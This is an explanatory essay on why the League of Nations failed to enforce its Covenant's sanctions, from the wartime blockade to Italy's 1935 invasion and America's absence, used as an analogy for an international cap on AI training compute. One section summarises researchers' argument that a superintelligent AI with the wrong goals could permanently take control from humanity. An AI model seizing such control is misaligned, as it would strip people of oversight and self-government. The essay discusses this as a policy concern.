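# Why the League of Nations Could Not Enforce Its Covenant, and What That Implies for Limits on AI Training Compute

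## The League, its sanctions and the idea of a limit on training compute

The League of Nations was the first worldwide organisation of governments whose main purpose was to keep the peace. The victors of the First World War designed it at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. It began work in January 1920 and closed in April 1946, after a second world war that it had failed to prevent. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, committed all members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its obligations. This commitment failed against great powers, most plainly after Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in 1935.

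Some AI researchers now want states to agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Such a limit would have to hold against powerful states that would rather not comply, which the League failed to restrain. The League's record is therefore worth studying, though a limit on training compute differs from a rule against aggressive war in ways that could make the comparison misleading.

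### What the members promised each other

The League worked through two bodies, the Assembly and the Council. Every member had one vote in the Assembly, which could debate anything affecting world peace. The Covenant reserved places on the much smaller Council for the main victorious powers and let the Assembly choose four other members. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took up their places, but the United States never did because its Senate rejected the treaty. President Woodrow Wilson had chaired the commission that drafted the Covenant, and he spent September 1919 touring the western states to defend it. *Woodrow Wilson's Case for the League of Nations* (Foley, 1923) arranges his speeches from that tour by subject, with his approval. In them, Wilson calls the Assembly "the talking body" and places all the League's power to act in the Council.

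Under the unanimity rule in Article 5 of the League of Nations Covenant, most decisions of the Assembly or the Council needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. Wilson thought this rule was the League's one weak point, and feared that the Council would do nothing on some critical occasion.

Members could still go to war, but they promised first to take any dangerous dispute to arbitration, to a court or to the Council, and then to wait three months after the ruling. Since the Council had up to six months to report, the delay could reach nine months, and Wilson predicted that no nation in the wrong would wait that long and still attack. Members also promised to respect one another's territory and independence, and to preserve them against outside attack.

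In such an arrangement, usually called collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. The phrase does not appear in the Covenant, but White notes in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security* that by 1935 it had come to describe the League's response to Italy.

Collective security differs from an alliance, which is made against a particular enemy. When France and Russia allied before 1914, each knew whom it expected to fight. Under the Covenant, the offender could be any signatory, including a friend or good customer of the states that had to punish it. Wilson drew this contrast in January 1917, when he asked the Senate for a "community of power" to replace the balance of power, in which armed blocs hold each other in check. A year later, as White points out, Wilson settled in his Fourteen Points for a more orthodox set of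 mutual guarantees between sovereign states.

League sanctions also differed from those a single government imposes for its own ends. Economic sanctions are cuts in trade, credit or other economic ties, and a state can use them against a rival without showing that the rival has broken any rule. One example is the British Empire's blockade of Bolshevik Russia, which The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* recounts. A government benefits from weakening a rival, but a League member with no quarrel of its own had to give up trade to uphold a rule. The Covenant's drafters recognized this problem and had members promise to support one another to limit their losses.

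### The blockade of 1914–1918

Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022) traces the League's sanctions to two delegates at the Paris Peace Conference: Lord Robert Cecil, Britain's wartime minister of blockade, and Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister. Both wanted to use against future aggressors the methods that the Allies had used on Germany and its partners. States had cut their enemies off from trade before, but Mulder argues that doing so in peacetime was new. Cecil still held to the idea in December 1920, when the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *The League's Weapon* reported him telling a League commission that blockade was the most effective weapon, and not cruel unless the pressure went on for long.

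The blockade of Germany, which the historian Alan Kramer describes in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020), lasted more than four years. British and French warships closed the Channel and the waters between Scotland and Norway in August 1914, and within a week German merchant ships had vanished from the oceans. But Germany kept importing through its neutral neighbours. In about a year, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. The Dutch sold their own food to Germany and bought replacements overseas. Germany's chancellor admitted in a secret meeting that without the neutrals' supplies the country would have lost the war in early 1916.

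Closing these gaps took years of bargaining. The Allies banned all German trade in March 1915, then pressed the neutrals to import no more than they had before the war. Informants in neutral ports, banks and insurance offices helped track cargoes. The United States entered the war in April 1917 and that July placed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands. By 1918 German imports had dropped to a fifth of their pre-war volume. During the war, between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases linked to hunger.

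Historians disagree about how much of this the blockade caused, and about whether it won the war. Routledge's description of Eric Osborne's history of the blockade ranks it among the chief factors in the victory, but concedes that it could not have been decisive before 1916. Kramer is much more doubtful. Germany had gone to war with many of its own suppliers, who would have stopped selling to it with or without a naval patrol. It had also sent its farm workers and horses to the army, and Kramer thinks that such domestic causes probably reduced its food supply more than the Allies did. German chemists learned to replace some imports, so that by the end of 1915 industry was making 90 percent of the nitrogen needed for explosives. Food was scarcer in the winter of 1916–1917, which Germany survived, than in the autumn of 1918, when its generals gave up. In Kramer's view, the Allies won on the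 battlefield, against an army running short of fuel and rubber.

Kramer's case seems stronger on food. Economic pressure still contributed to the defeat through the fuel shortage, but it worked slowly and in combination with armies. In 1919, however, both the victors and the defeated believed the blockade had been decisive, according to Lawfare's summary of Mulder, so its advocates found it promising and its likely targets feared it.

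### Wilson's "deadly remedy"

Wilson stated this belief most boldly in a September 1919 speech, *Address at Convention Hall in Kansas City, Missouri* (Wilson, 1919). He asked whether League members would take up arms against a state that broke its word, and answered that they would do something "very much more terrible than that". They would boycott the state, letting no goods, letters, telegrams or travellers in or out. Wilson compared the offender to a merchant who breaks an agreement and finds that all the neighbours have deserted the shop, so nobody needs to send for the police. He predicted that there would be "no more fighting after that".

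In the speeches in Foley, Wilson argued that every European country depends on others for some necessity and that none could live for six months without imports. He said the boycott would be automatic, with no "if" or "but", and nearly complete, since every major nation except Germany would belong to the League. He knew that the blockade of 1914–1918 had leaked and mentioned the Swedish ore that had kept German munitions factories going, but he was confident that "the Swedish door would be shut this time". He expected disgrace to add to the hardship, and the resulting "economic, peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" to make force unnecessary.

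Much of this was reasonable, since European industry did depend on imports and a boycott that everyone joined would have been formidable. But Wilson relied too heavily on the wartime blockade, which did not show that a boycott alone could stop an aggressor in six months. The blockade had taken years to have a serious effect, and a navy had enforced it during the largest land war yet fought.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes raised a different objection in a 1924 memorandum to the League's economic body, quoted in The Nation. He warned that reprisals against the aggressor might not work and might be hard to tell apart from acts of war. He preferred giving help to the victim.

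### A substitute for force, or the first step towards it

Keynes's second worry concerns a question the founders had left unsettled, which was whether economic sanctions would replace military force or be backed by it. Wilson saw the boycott as a substitute for war. But Article 16 of the Covenant put the economic cut-off first and then required the Council to recommend what armed forces members should contribute. The Spectator (1935) described the same order to British readers, with severe economic and political pressure at once and military action only if necessary.

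Sanctions meant to replace force work differently from sanctions meant to lead to it, even though both begin with the same act. If the target expects no army to follow, it need only work out whether it can outlast the shortages. If it thinks force may follow, it must also reckon with warships, but the states imposing the sanctions must then be ready to fight, because the target may strike before the shortages weaken it. A government that has chosen sanctions to avoid a war will be tempted to leave out whichever measure looks most likely to start one, and that may well be the measure that would hurt the target most.

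The founders did little to make the military step workable, so in practice the League had few means beyond economic pressure. France asked for an international army, but Britain and the United States refused. Every member had to cut off trade, but the Council could only recommend force. Percy Corbett, an interwar lawyer whom White discusses, concluded that each member would decide for itself whether to fight.

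### Training compute and the case for limiting it

Today's leading AI models are very large sets of numbers, which computers adjust little by little using huge quantities of data in a process called training. Training consists of simple arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It differs from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it can perform per second.

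AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. Since chips differ in power, analysts express quantities of them in H100-equivalents, after a chip made by the American company Nvidia; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The compute of a training run follows from a short formula:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

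An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 of these chips perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and 100 chips do so in a little under ten months.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which governments would ban a training run or require approval for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a ban above 10^24 FLOP and compulsory approval from 10^22 upwards. The ban threshold is deliberately low, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that predates the paper, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

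Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They argue that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and that training shapes a model's behaviour without letting engineers choose its goals or reliably inspect them. In their view, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could take control from humanity for good, so governments should stop the largest training runs until someone knows how to make such systems safe. People who doubt this argument may still want a limit because they fear mass unemployment, AI-assisted weapons or a destabilised balance between nuclear powers.

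Would-be regulators are drawn to compute because they can count it. Nobody knows in advance how much training produces a dangerous model, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. A threshold that looks cautious when states agree to it may therefore be lax a few years later.

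Scher and colleagues list many of the agreement's serious drawbacks, including forgone benefits, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead. They also concede that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect the danger of such abuse to be greater if AI development continues on its present course. Others who take the dangers of AI seriously would rather license developers, pool the work in one international project, or race ahead while slowing rivals.

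A country that paused AI development alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This is why there is interest in an agreement between states, which would then have to be enforced. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on training compute exists, so the League's record of what governments did under pressure can only be compared with proposals.

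### Five questions for both cases

Wilson's confidence rested on assumptions about five matters. Anyone who proposes a compute limit across countries has to make assumptions about them too.

1. Who decides that there is a breach? Armies crossing a frontier are hard to hide, though governments can still argue over what the fighting amounts to. A training run takes place inside a building, and from outside it may look like permitted work.
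2. Who is outside? The neutrals kept Germany supplied for years. A compute agreement would have to worry about any state with AI chips to sell, or data centres to rent out, that had not signed.
3. What do the senders cut off? Wilson spoke of everything, down to the post. A narrower embargo costs the senders less, and works only if the target badly needs the goods on the list and cannot replace them.
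4. How fast does it hurt? The measure that counts is the time the offender needs to finish, whether that means conquering a country or completing a training run.
5. What stands behind it? If the target puts up with the sanctions and carries on, the senders must either do something more or accept the result, and the target will have tried to guess which before it began.

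## Who decided that the Covenant had been broken

The Covenant did not say who would decide whether a state had broken it. Wilson promised American audiences that the boycott would start automatically, and the wording of Article 16 supported him, but someone first had to conclude that a violation had occurred. League members argued for fifteen years about who that should be. Their eventual answer let them act against Italy in 1935 despite its objections, but it also let each member decide how much to do.

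### From a quarrel to a breach

The Covenant, reprinted with historical notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, set out steps for handling disputes. In Article 12, members promised to seek a ruling and wait three months before fighting. In Article 13, which dealt with arbitration and courts, they agreed to carry out any award and not to attack a state that complied with it. Article 15 sent every other dangerous dispute to the Council. Either party could refer such a dispute by notifying the Secretary-General, so the other could not keep it from the Council.

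If the Council failed to settle the dispute, it published a report with recommendations. If every Council member apart from the disputing parties supported the report, League members could not go to war with a party that accepted its recommendations. Otherwise, members kept the right to take whatever action they thought "necessary for the maintenance of right and justice", which could include war once three months had passed since the report.

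Sanctions under Article 16 applied only to a member that went to war in disregard of Articles 12, 13 or 15, which mostly concerned procedure and delay. The Covenant therefore permitted some wars. An aggressor with one ally on the Council could hope that the Council's report would not be unanimous, wait three months and attack without breaking these rules.

Two other articles, 10 and 11, were broader but weaker. Under Article 10, members guaranteed each other's territory and independence, but Article 16 did not list a breach of this guarantee among the grounds for sanctions. The Council could only "advise upon the means" of fulfilling it. Article 11 made any war or threat of war the concern of the whole League and allowed the League to take any action it thought wise, but set no penalty. Both applied before fighting began, when pressure might still have prevented it.

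### Two duties in Article 16

Under the first paragraph of Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises "shall ipso facto be deemed to have committed an act of war" against all the others. *Ipso facto* means "by that very fact", so the offence itself was supposed to trigger the response. The other members undertook "immediately" to end all trade and financial relations with the offender and all contact between its nationals and their own. They also had to stop its nationals from dealing with those of any other state, including states outside the League. The paragraph mentioned neither a vote nor the Council.

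The second paragraph let the Council only recommend armed force. A government therefore broke the treaty if it went on trading with the offender, but not if it declined to use force.

Even the economic duty applied only if a member had gone to war in disregard of its promises. Governments that attack their neighbours usually claim to be defending themselves, as Italy did in 1935. If the Council ruled on such claims, its finding could bind every member on the same day, whereas fifty governments ruling for themselves might reach different conclusions, or the same conclusion at different times.

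### The small states ask for room

Some members found the literal text alarming. The Scandinavian governments proposed an amendment under which the Council could let a member in serious danger keep up some trade with the offender. The University of Pennsylvania Law Review's *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, published soon after the Locarno treaties of October 1925, quotes Sweden's argument that a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect the economic interests that the blockade threatened. Without the amendment, Sweden would have had to join the blockade even if doing so put its own independence at risk.

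Switzerland had a different difficulty because 15 percent of its residents were foreigners, and Article 16 required members to cut off the offender's nationals wherever they lived. Giuseppe Motta, the Swiss delegate, wanted members to cut off the offender's territory instead, so that Switzerland would not have to wage economic war on its own residents. France disagreed. It had judged enemy trade by nationality since September 1914, because a German merchant in a neutral port could work for Germany as well as one in Hamburg.

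The League's first Assembly gave these questions to a subcommittee under Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa. Its other members came from Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia. In December 1920 the Assembly asked the Council to set up an International Blockade Commission, which included Britain, France, Italy, Japan and four smaller states. The commission met in August 1921, after the League had asked governments what they had learned from blockading Germany.

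The Assembly then debated who should judge a breach. Carlo Schanzer of Italy thought it dangerous to let each state decide for itself when to start a blockade. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia, a new state with a long frontier and a large German minority, went further and argued that the Council alone should rule on a breach and order members to act. The Dutch delegate wanted each government to judge freely, and Cecil and Britain's H. A. L. Fisher supported him. Cecil added that once the Council had told members that the obligation had arisen, they had a moral duty to work closely together. Japan's delegate wanted sovereign states to keep the right to decide and the Council to direct the action, but he did not fully explain how both could happen.

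The advocates of national judgement won when the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on 4 October 1921, later reprinted in the New Zealand Evening Post's *Economic Sanctions* (1935). The fourth resolution required each government to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. A member that neglected its duties under Article 16 would break the treaty, but each member judged whether those duties had arisen.

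Other resolutions loosened the timing and extent of the pressure. The Blockade Commission had suggested that the Council "fix" the date for sanctions to begin, but the Assembly let the Council only "recommend" one. The Council would also propose a joint plan for each case, and some states could postpone their part if this helped the plan or reduced their losses. Members could begin by withdrawing the heads of their diplomatic missions and leaving their consuls in place. They could increase the pressure if it went on for long, but would cut off civilians' food only if other measures had clearly failed. Members would sever relations between people based on where they lived rather than their nationality.

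The third resolution also weakened the words "act of war". An offender's attack gave the other members a right to declare war on it, but did not by itself put them at war. This removed one of the small states' greatest fears, and with it the suggestion that sanctions would lead directly to fighting.

In some respects the resolutions were sensible. No committee in 1921 could have listed the right measures against every possible offender, and a sudden total embargo might have ruined a small neighbour before it hurt a large aggressor. The Assembly also told governments to pass the necessary laws in advance, so that they could act at short notice. But the resolutions made it hard to predict what the members would do. A government planning an attack could expect all its trade to stop at once under the original text, but after 1921 it could reasonably expect the members to discuss what to do instead.

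### Rules for guidance

The resolutions could not change the Covenant. An amendment needed ratification by every state on the Council and by a majority of the Assembly's members, so any Council member could block one by not ratifying it. The Assembly called its resolutions "rules for guidance", meant to serve until amendments to Article 16 came into force.

Those amendments would have given the Council a larger role. According to the US State Department, the Council would have given its opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the accused state or its victim. It would also have told members when it recommended starting economic pressure, and could have postponed the measures for particular members. Too few governments ratified the amendments for them to take effect. The treaty therefore still required an immediate and total break with the offending state, while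 the League's non-binding guide described a gradual and partial one.

Governments came to rely on the 1921 resolutions. When the Assembly met over Italy's invasion in October 1935, Motta told it that Switzerland's duty to join in economic sanctions was "not absolute" and that members had to read it in light of those resolutions. Switzerland accepted that Italy had broken the Covenant, but would refuse any measure that, in its own judgment, endangered its neutrality. Chile's delegate also said that any measures should follow the resolutions.

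### Two attempts to make the response automatic

France and several of its eastern European allies thought the guarantee was now too weak to rely on. In 1923 the Assembly sent governments a Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance, which was meant to exchange security for disarmament. If fighting broke out, the Council would have four days to decide which party was the victim. The other signatories would then have to help the victim if it had reduced its armaments as agreed. They would not have to send forces to another continent.

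Ramsay MacDonald's British government rejected the plan in July 1924. It doubted that the Council could reliably identify an aggressor, and thought the promised help was too uncertain to justify any state's disarming. The rule about continents suited France but was of little use to Britain, whose empire had territory on all of them and whose navy would probably have to do much of the enforcement. Britain's self-governing dominions, the Scandinavian states and the Netherlands also disliked the extra commitments.

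MacDonald and the French prime minister, Édouard Herriot, then backed a different scheme, the Geneva Protocol, which the Assembly approved on 2 October 1924. The Protocol defined the aggressor by conduct, so that the Council would not have to work out who had started a war. A state that went to war after refusing arbitration, or after rejecting the result, counted as the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. If this test did not clearly identify the aggressor, the Council had to order an armistice, and whichever side refused it became the aggressor.

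The Protocol reversed the effect of the unanimity rule. One dissenter could block action in an ordinary Council vote, but under the Protocol could stop the Council from excusing a presumed aggressor. The Council "shall call upon the signatory States to apply forthwith" the sanctions. If both sides qualified as aggressors, both would face sanctions. According to *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, the Protocol also backed the economic measures directly with military force.

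The lawyer David Hunter Miller, who had helped to draft the Covenant, finished a legal study of the Protocol that December. In the foreword to *The Geneva Protocol* (Miller, 1925), he wrote that the Protocol's form was "certainly not yet finally written". This was too hopeful, because MacDonald had lost office within weeks of the Assembly's vote, and in March 1925 the new Conservative foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Council that Britain would not accept the Protocol. The dominions did not want to be bound to act in distant quarrels, and British ministers feared that the Royal Navy would have to enforce a blockade against American merchant ships. Without Britain's navy and trade, the plan had little value, and it never came into force.

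Chamberlain preferred narrower guarantees, and later that year Britain joined one at Locarno for the frontiers between Germany, France and Belgium. Britain had rejected the Protocol's plan for automatic sanctions, but the Locarno powers kept a clause from it that made each state's contribution depend on its geography and armaments. To bring Germany into the League, they agreed that this clause would govern its duties under Article 16. In October 1935 Austria's delegate cited this agreement when explaining why his country could not join the others in imposing sanctions.

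These failures had more to do with who would bear the burden of enforcement than with drafting. France expected to need help and wanted it guaranteed, while Britain expected to provide it and wanted to decide in each case whether the dispute justified it.

### What one vote could block

Many people have blamed the unanimity rule for paralysing the League. The drafters had considered a looser rule. White describes a plan by the South African general Jan Smuts under which a veto would have needed at least three Council members. The drafters chose full unanimity at Cecil's suggestion, but wrote several exceptions into the text.

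| Article | Action | Agreement needed | Could the accused state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Settling procedure, appointing an inquiry | A majority of those present | No |
| 10 | Advising how to protect a member's territory | Everyone present | Yes |
| 11 | Acting on a war or threat of war | Everyone present | Yes |
| 15 | A Council report that restrained members from war | All Council members except the parties | No, but another Council member could |
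| 15 | An Assembly report with the same force | All Council members and a majority of the rest, except the parties | No, but another Council member could |
| 16(1) | Cutting off trade and finance | No collective vote; each member judged | No |
| 16(2) | Recommending armed force | Lawyers disagreed | Lawyers disagreed |
| 16(4) | Expelling a member | All other Council members | No |

A single vote was most powerful under Articles 10 and 11, which gave the League its main means of acting early. Japan used this power in 1931 against a resolution on withdrawing its troops from Manchuria. The same power could also protect weak states. In 1923 the only opposing vote, cast by Persia, a small state with powerful neighbours, blocked a resolution that would have let each government decide how far Article 10 obliged it to use force.

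The Council's practice further weakened the unanimity rule. The lawyer Julius Stone, whose 1933 study White discusses, found that the Council did not treat an abstention as breaking unanimity. When the Council expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, the decision counted as unanimous even though three members abstained and two were absent. There was also a respectable argument that the rule covered only decisions, so a majority could make recommendations. John Williams, another lawyer of the time, applied it to the Council's advice on armed force, but the Council never tested it by recommending a war against a great power.

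### How the members got round Italy

Williams argued in 1936 that Article 16 gave each League member a duty to impose sanctions, which required no Council decision. Williams was replying to people who had claimed, before the League imposed sanctions on Italy, that only a unanimous Council could act. They said that Article 16, unlike Article 15, had no provision for ignoring the accused state's vote, so Italy could use its permanent Council seat to block sanctions. Williams found no support for this view in the letter or the spirit of Article 16.

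The events of October 1935 followed Williams's reading. Italian troops invaded on 3 October. On 7 October the Council dealt with two reports in different ways, according to the minutes that Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs published in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936). The first report, on the origins of the dispute, came under Article 15. Thirteen members and Ethiopia voted for it, and Italy voted against it. Since the parties' votes did not count, the president declared the report "adopted unanimously".

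The second report concluded that Italy had gone to war in disregard of Article 12. Instead of holding a formal vote, the president asked each member in turn for an opinion, and recorded that fourteen, including Ethiopia, believed that a war in breach of the Covenant had begun. Baron Aloisi, the Italian delegate, asked for one day to consult his government. The president refused, and said that Italy could state its case at a later meeting.

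The Assembly met two days later. Its president was Beneš, who in 1921 had opposed the system now in use and wanted the Council alone to rule on a breach. He told delegates that the League needed "the assent of each Government individually" and that he would not propose a vote. Governments that disagreed or had reservations could speak, and he would take the others' silence as agreement with the fourteen. Aloisi protested that silence could not count as consent. Beneš asked the Assembly whether it still accepted the procedure, and nobody else objected.

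Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to join the finding that Italy had broken the Covenant. Austria cited its debt to Italy and the danger to small economies, Hungary its dependence on the Italian market, and Albania its alliance with Italy. Any of them could have stopped the League under a strict unanimity rule, but each state decided only for itself, so some fifty others went ahead.

The Assembly then recommended that members other than Italy and Ethiopia form a committee to coordinate their measures. The unanimity rule in Article 5 applied to the Assembly and the Council but not to this committee, and Italy had no seat on it. The committee adopted its first proposal on 11 October, eight days after the invasion.

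### The veto or the separate judgements

The decision took only those eight days, so it is difficult to blame the veto for the failure of sanctions. The longer delay came earlier, after Ethiopia asked the Council on 17 March 1935 to examine the dispute under Article 15. Italy was already sending troops to its East African colonies, but the Council did not treat that procedure as applicable until September. Italy argued that a bilateral treaty of 1928 should come first, but Article 15 gave Italy no power to keep the case away from the Council. The other members allowed the delay because they still hoped for a settlement.

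The earlier case of Japan is even stronger evidence. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan over Manchuria. Japan's opposing vote did not count, but no sanctions followed. Aloisi, defending Italy, asked why nobody had spoken of sanctions then or during the war between Bolivia and Paraguay. The question was self-serving but fair. The rules let the League override a great power's vote in both 1933 and 1935, and the outcomes differed because governments chose differently.

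The veto did harm, mainly before an aggressor was fully committed. Under Article 11, a state could block a Council demand when backing down would still have been easy. Once a war in breach of the Covenant had started, the greater weakness was that each state decided for itself whether the Covenant had been broken and how to respond. A government could avoid sanctions without defying a League ruling by concluding that the facts were unclear, or by accepting that there had been a breach and pleading special circumstances. Each government also had reason to wait for its neighbours, since a state that gave up its trade alone would hurt itself without stopping the aggressor.

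For this reason, some lawyers in the 1930s thought the League needed a collective judgement. White, writing much later, defends the Covenant's design. He argues that it gave members enough power to build an effective system, and that it had the advantage of not making their duty to act depend on a Council decision. In the United Nations, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto such decisions, and White cites James Brierly's complaint in 1946 that the UN's founders had created a body "that can neither decide nor act".

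White is right that the text left enough room for action, but that only partly defends it. When each government decides for itself, the system works only if most governments want the same thing, and collective security is supposed to hold even when they do not. Yet a compulsory ruling would not have removed Sweden's fear of occupation or Britain's reluctance to use its navy, and governments had already rejected two plans for one. Leaving judgement to each state was the more serious flaw in the sanctions system, but many states made it a condition of belonging. White notes that after the sanctions on Italy had failed, a majority of the Assembly made the duty to impose sanctions optional.

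## The absence of the United States

League members found a way around Italy's vote in 1935, but no procedure could bind states that had never joined, the most important of which was the United States. American farms, factories and oil wells could supply much of what League members might withhold from an aggressor, and the US Navy was strong enough to challenge anyone who stopped the ships carrying those goods.

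### Two defeats in the Senate

The Covenant was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty with Germany, so senators voted on the two together. Wilson submitted the treaty in July 1919, and ratification needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was the unofficial leader of the Republican majority. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, he objected particularly to Article 10, which guaranteed members' territory and independence, because he thought it obliged every member to help any other that was attacked.

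In *The Senate and the League of Nations*, Lodge (1919) proposed fourteen reservations, or conditions on American consent. Under the second, the United States would accept no obligation under Article 10, and no obligation to use its forces under any article, unless Congress approved it in the particular case. The Constitution already gave Congress the sole power to declare war, so Lodge's supporters could present this reservation as simply restating American law. Wilson had warned on his western tour that such wording would cut the heart out of the Covenant, according to a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers. The Senate adopted the reservation on 13 November 1919 by 46 votes to 33.

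Five days later Wilson wrote to Gilbert Hitchcock, the Nebraska senator who led the treaty's Democratic supporters. He called Lodge's resolution a "nullification of the treaty" and asked the treaty's friends to vote against it. On 19 November most of them did, as did Republicans who opposed any League, and the treaty with reservations failed by 39 to 55. The treaty without reservations then failed by 38 to 53.

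In January 1920 five Democrats and four Republicans met informally for two weeks to look for a compromise. Lodge and Hitchcock gave separate accounts of the talks in *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace With Germany* (1920). The talks made progress on several smaller points but broke down over Article 10. Hitchcock's side offered new wording, and Lodge replied that he could accept no change.

Before the final vote, on 19 March 1920, the Senate extended the Article 10 reservation to economic measures. Under the text in the Congressional Record (1920), the United States had no duty to protect another country with its forces, "its resources, or any form of economic discrimination", unless Congress decided otherwise. In the final vote, 49 senators supported the treaty and 35 opposed it, leaving it seven votes short of two-thirds. Hitchcock was among the 35. Robert Owen, an Oklahoma Democrat who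 voted in favour, complained that the two parties' versions hardly differed. He did not believe any Democrat would have opposed the treaty without thinking that Wilson wanted it defeated.

Most senators were therefore willing to join the League on some terms, but the country stayed out because its leaders could not agree on which. The US State Department notes that under a separate treaty with Germany, signed in August 1921, no League action could bind the United States without its express consent. American diplomats still attended some of the Allies' conferences, but only to watch. One ambassador's instructions from April 1920, reprinted in the State Department's *The United States and the Settlement*, were to "express no opinion and take no action".

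### What the reservations left of the boycott

Article 16 imposed the duty to boycott an aggressor, and the Article 10 reservation did not remove it. On 18 March 1920 James Reed, a Missouri Democrat, proposed going further by refusing any obligation to use American forces or economic resources under any article of the treaty. The Senate rejected this by 52 to 17, as Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 244* (1920) records. The roll call does not show why senators voted as they did, and some may have been tired of amendments. Had the United States joined, however, it would still have been formally required to stop trading with a state that broke the Covenant.

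Lodge's eleventh reservation, which addressed Article 16, would have let the United States allow nationals of a Covenant-breaking state to keep dealing with Americans if they lived outside that state. If Italy had broken the Covenant, an Italian importer in New York or Buenos Aires could have kept his American suppliers, while a firm in Milan would have lost them. During the January talks someone proposed limiting the exemption to people living in the United States, but the senators reached no decision.

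This would have left a loophole, since an importer in Buenos Aires could ship goods on to Milan. But the American position was not unusual. Switzerland wanted much the same for its foreign residents, and in October 1921 the League's Assembly chose residence over nationality as the test.

### How an outside supplier weakens an embargo

An outside supplier is a state that an embargo does not bind and that can sell the embargoed good to the target. The neutral states around Germany were outside suppliers during the war. The Allies eventually put pressure on them by rationing their imports, but nobody could do the same to the United States.

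Suppose the target uses 100 units of some good a year and imports all of it, 70 units from the states imposing the embargo and 30 from an outsider. If the outsider still sells 30 units after the embargo begins, the target is 70 units short. If the outsider can raise its sales to 60 units, the target is only 40 short. The states imposing the embargo lose 70 units of sales in either case.

The effect on timing can be larger. Suppose the target began with 35 units in store and could save 20 a year by rationing civilians.

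| | Imports per year | Shortage per year | How long 35 units in store last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider sells as before, no rationing | 30 | 70 | 6 months |
| Outsider expands, no rationing | 60 | 40 | 10½ months |
| Outsider sells as before, with rationing | 30 | 50 | About 8½ months |
| Outsider expands, with rationing | 60 | 20 | 21 months |

With rationing, the outsider's extra 30 units more than double the time the target has to finish its war. If rationing saved 40 units, the target could carry on indefinitely. Wilson's six-month figure depended on no other country taking up the lost trade.

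The outsider has good reason to take up the embargoed trade. In the example, its sales double, and a target short of supplies will probably pay more. If the price rises by half, the outsider's revenue triples. It may also keep some of its new customers when the embargo ends. This can happen even if the outsider's government does not favour the aggressor, because private firms will respond to the orders unless their government stops them.

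League members could foresee this, and it affected whether they would withhold their own goods. In the example, the first 30 units that the senders withhold have no effect, because the outsider replaces them all. A government that supplies 25 units and acts alone just loses its customers to a competitor. Even if all the senders act, a shortage of 40 units may be too small to stop the war, in which case they have all lost trade for nothing. A government that expects this will want to keep trading, and if several do, they weaken the embargo before the outsider has sold anything extra.

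Politicians in several member states argued that the absence of major powers weakened the League. Australia's leader of the opposition, quoted in Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1925), called it "a waste of money" to support the League while big nations stayed outside. In March 1925, Austen Chamberlain told the League Council why Britain would not accept the Geneva Protocol, the plan for automatic sanctions. According to the cabled report in Papers Past's *Geneva Protocol*, he said that the economic sanction could have been a weapon of incalculable power, but that the existence of powerful economies outside the League had changed this. In a cable from the same week in the National Library of New Zealand, Canada's government cited the effect of America's absence on attempts to enforce sanctions, especially for countries that bordered the United States.

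An outsider can replace embargoed goods only if it has spare capacity and a route to the target, and if the target can pay. Sanctioning states can reduce the foreign currency the target has to spend by also refusing to buy its exports. An outsider matters much more for a good it dominates than for one that dozens of countries produce. The obvious example in the interwar years was oil, of which the United States produced about two-thirds of the world's supply (Strang, 2024, *Collective failure*).

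### The blockade problem

The states imposing sanctions could also stop an outsider's ships. Navies at war had long claimed a right to intercept neutral merchant ships and seize cargoes bound for the enemy, and neutral governments had long disputed how far that right extended. Britain relied on this right in 1914–1918. The United States resented the British practice while neutral and never fully adopted it after entering the war. American Foreign Relations' *Freedom of the Seas* notes that the country used blacklists and postal censorship but did not join the blockade or send neutral ships into port to be searched.

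Wilson's League would have made the dispute over neutral rights much less important, because almost every state would have belonged and a blockade would have affected few neutrals. Once the Senate had rejected the treaty, the largest neutral in the next crisis was likely to be the United States, and the navy enforcing the blockade was likely to be Britain's. The Assembly's resolutions of 1921 made the Admiralty's position worse by allowing members to impose sanctions without going to war, since a navy at peace has a weak legal claim to stop a third country's ships.

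Under a League embargo, Britain would have had to either let American freighters reach the aggressor, which would weaken the embargo, or stop them and risk a quarrel with the United States. The United States had won equality with Britain in battleships in 1922, and its officers had drawn up War Plan Red, a plan for fighting the British Empire.

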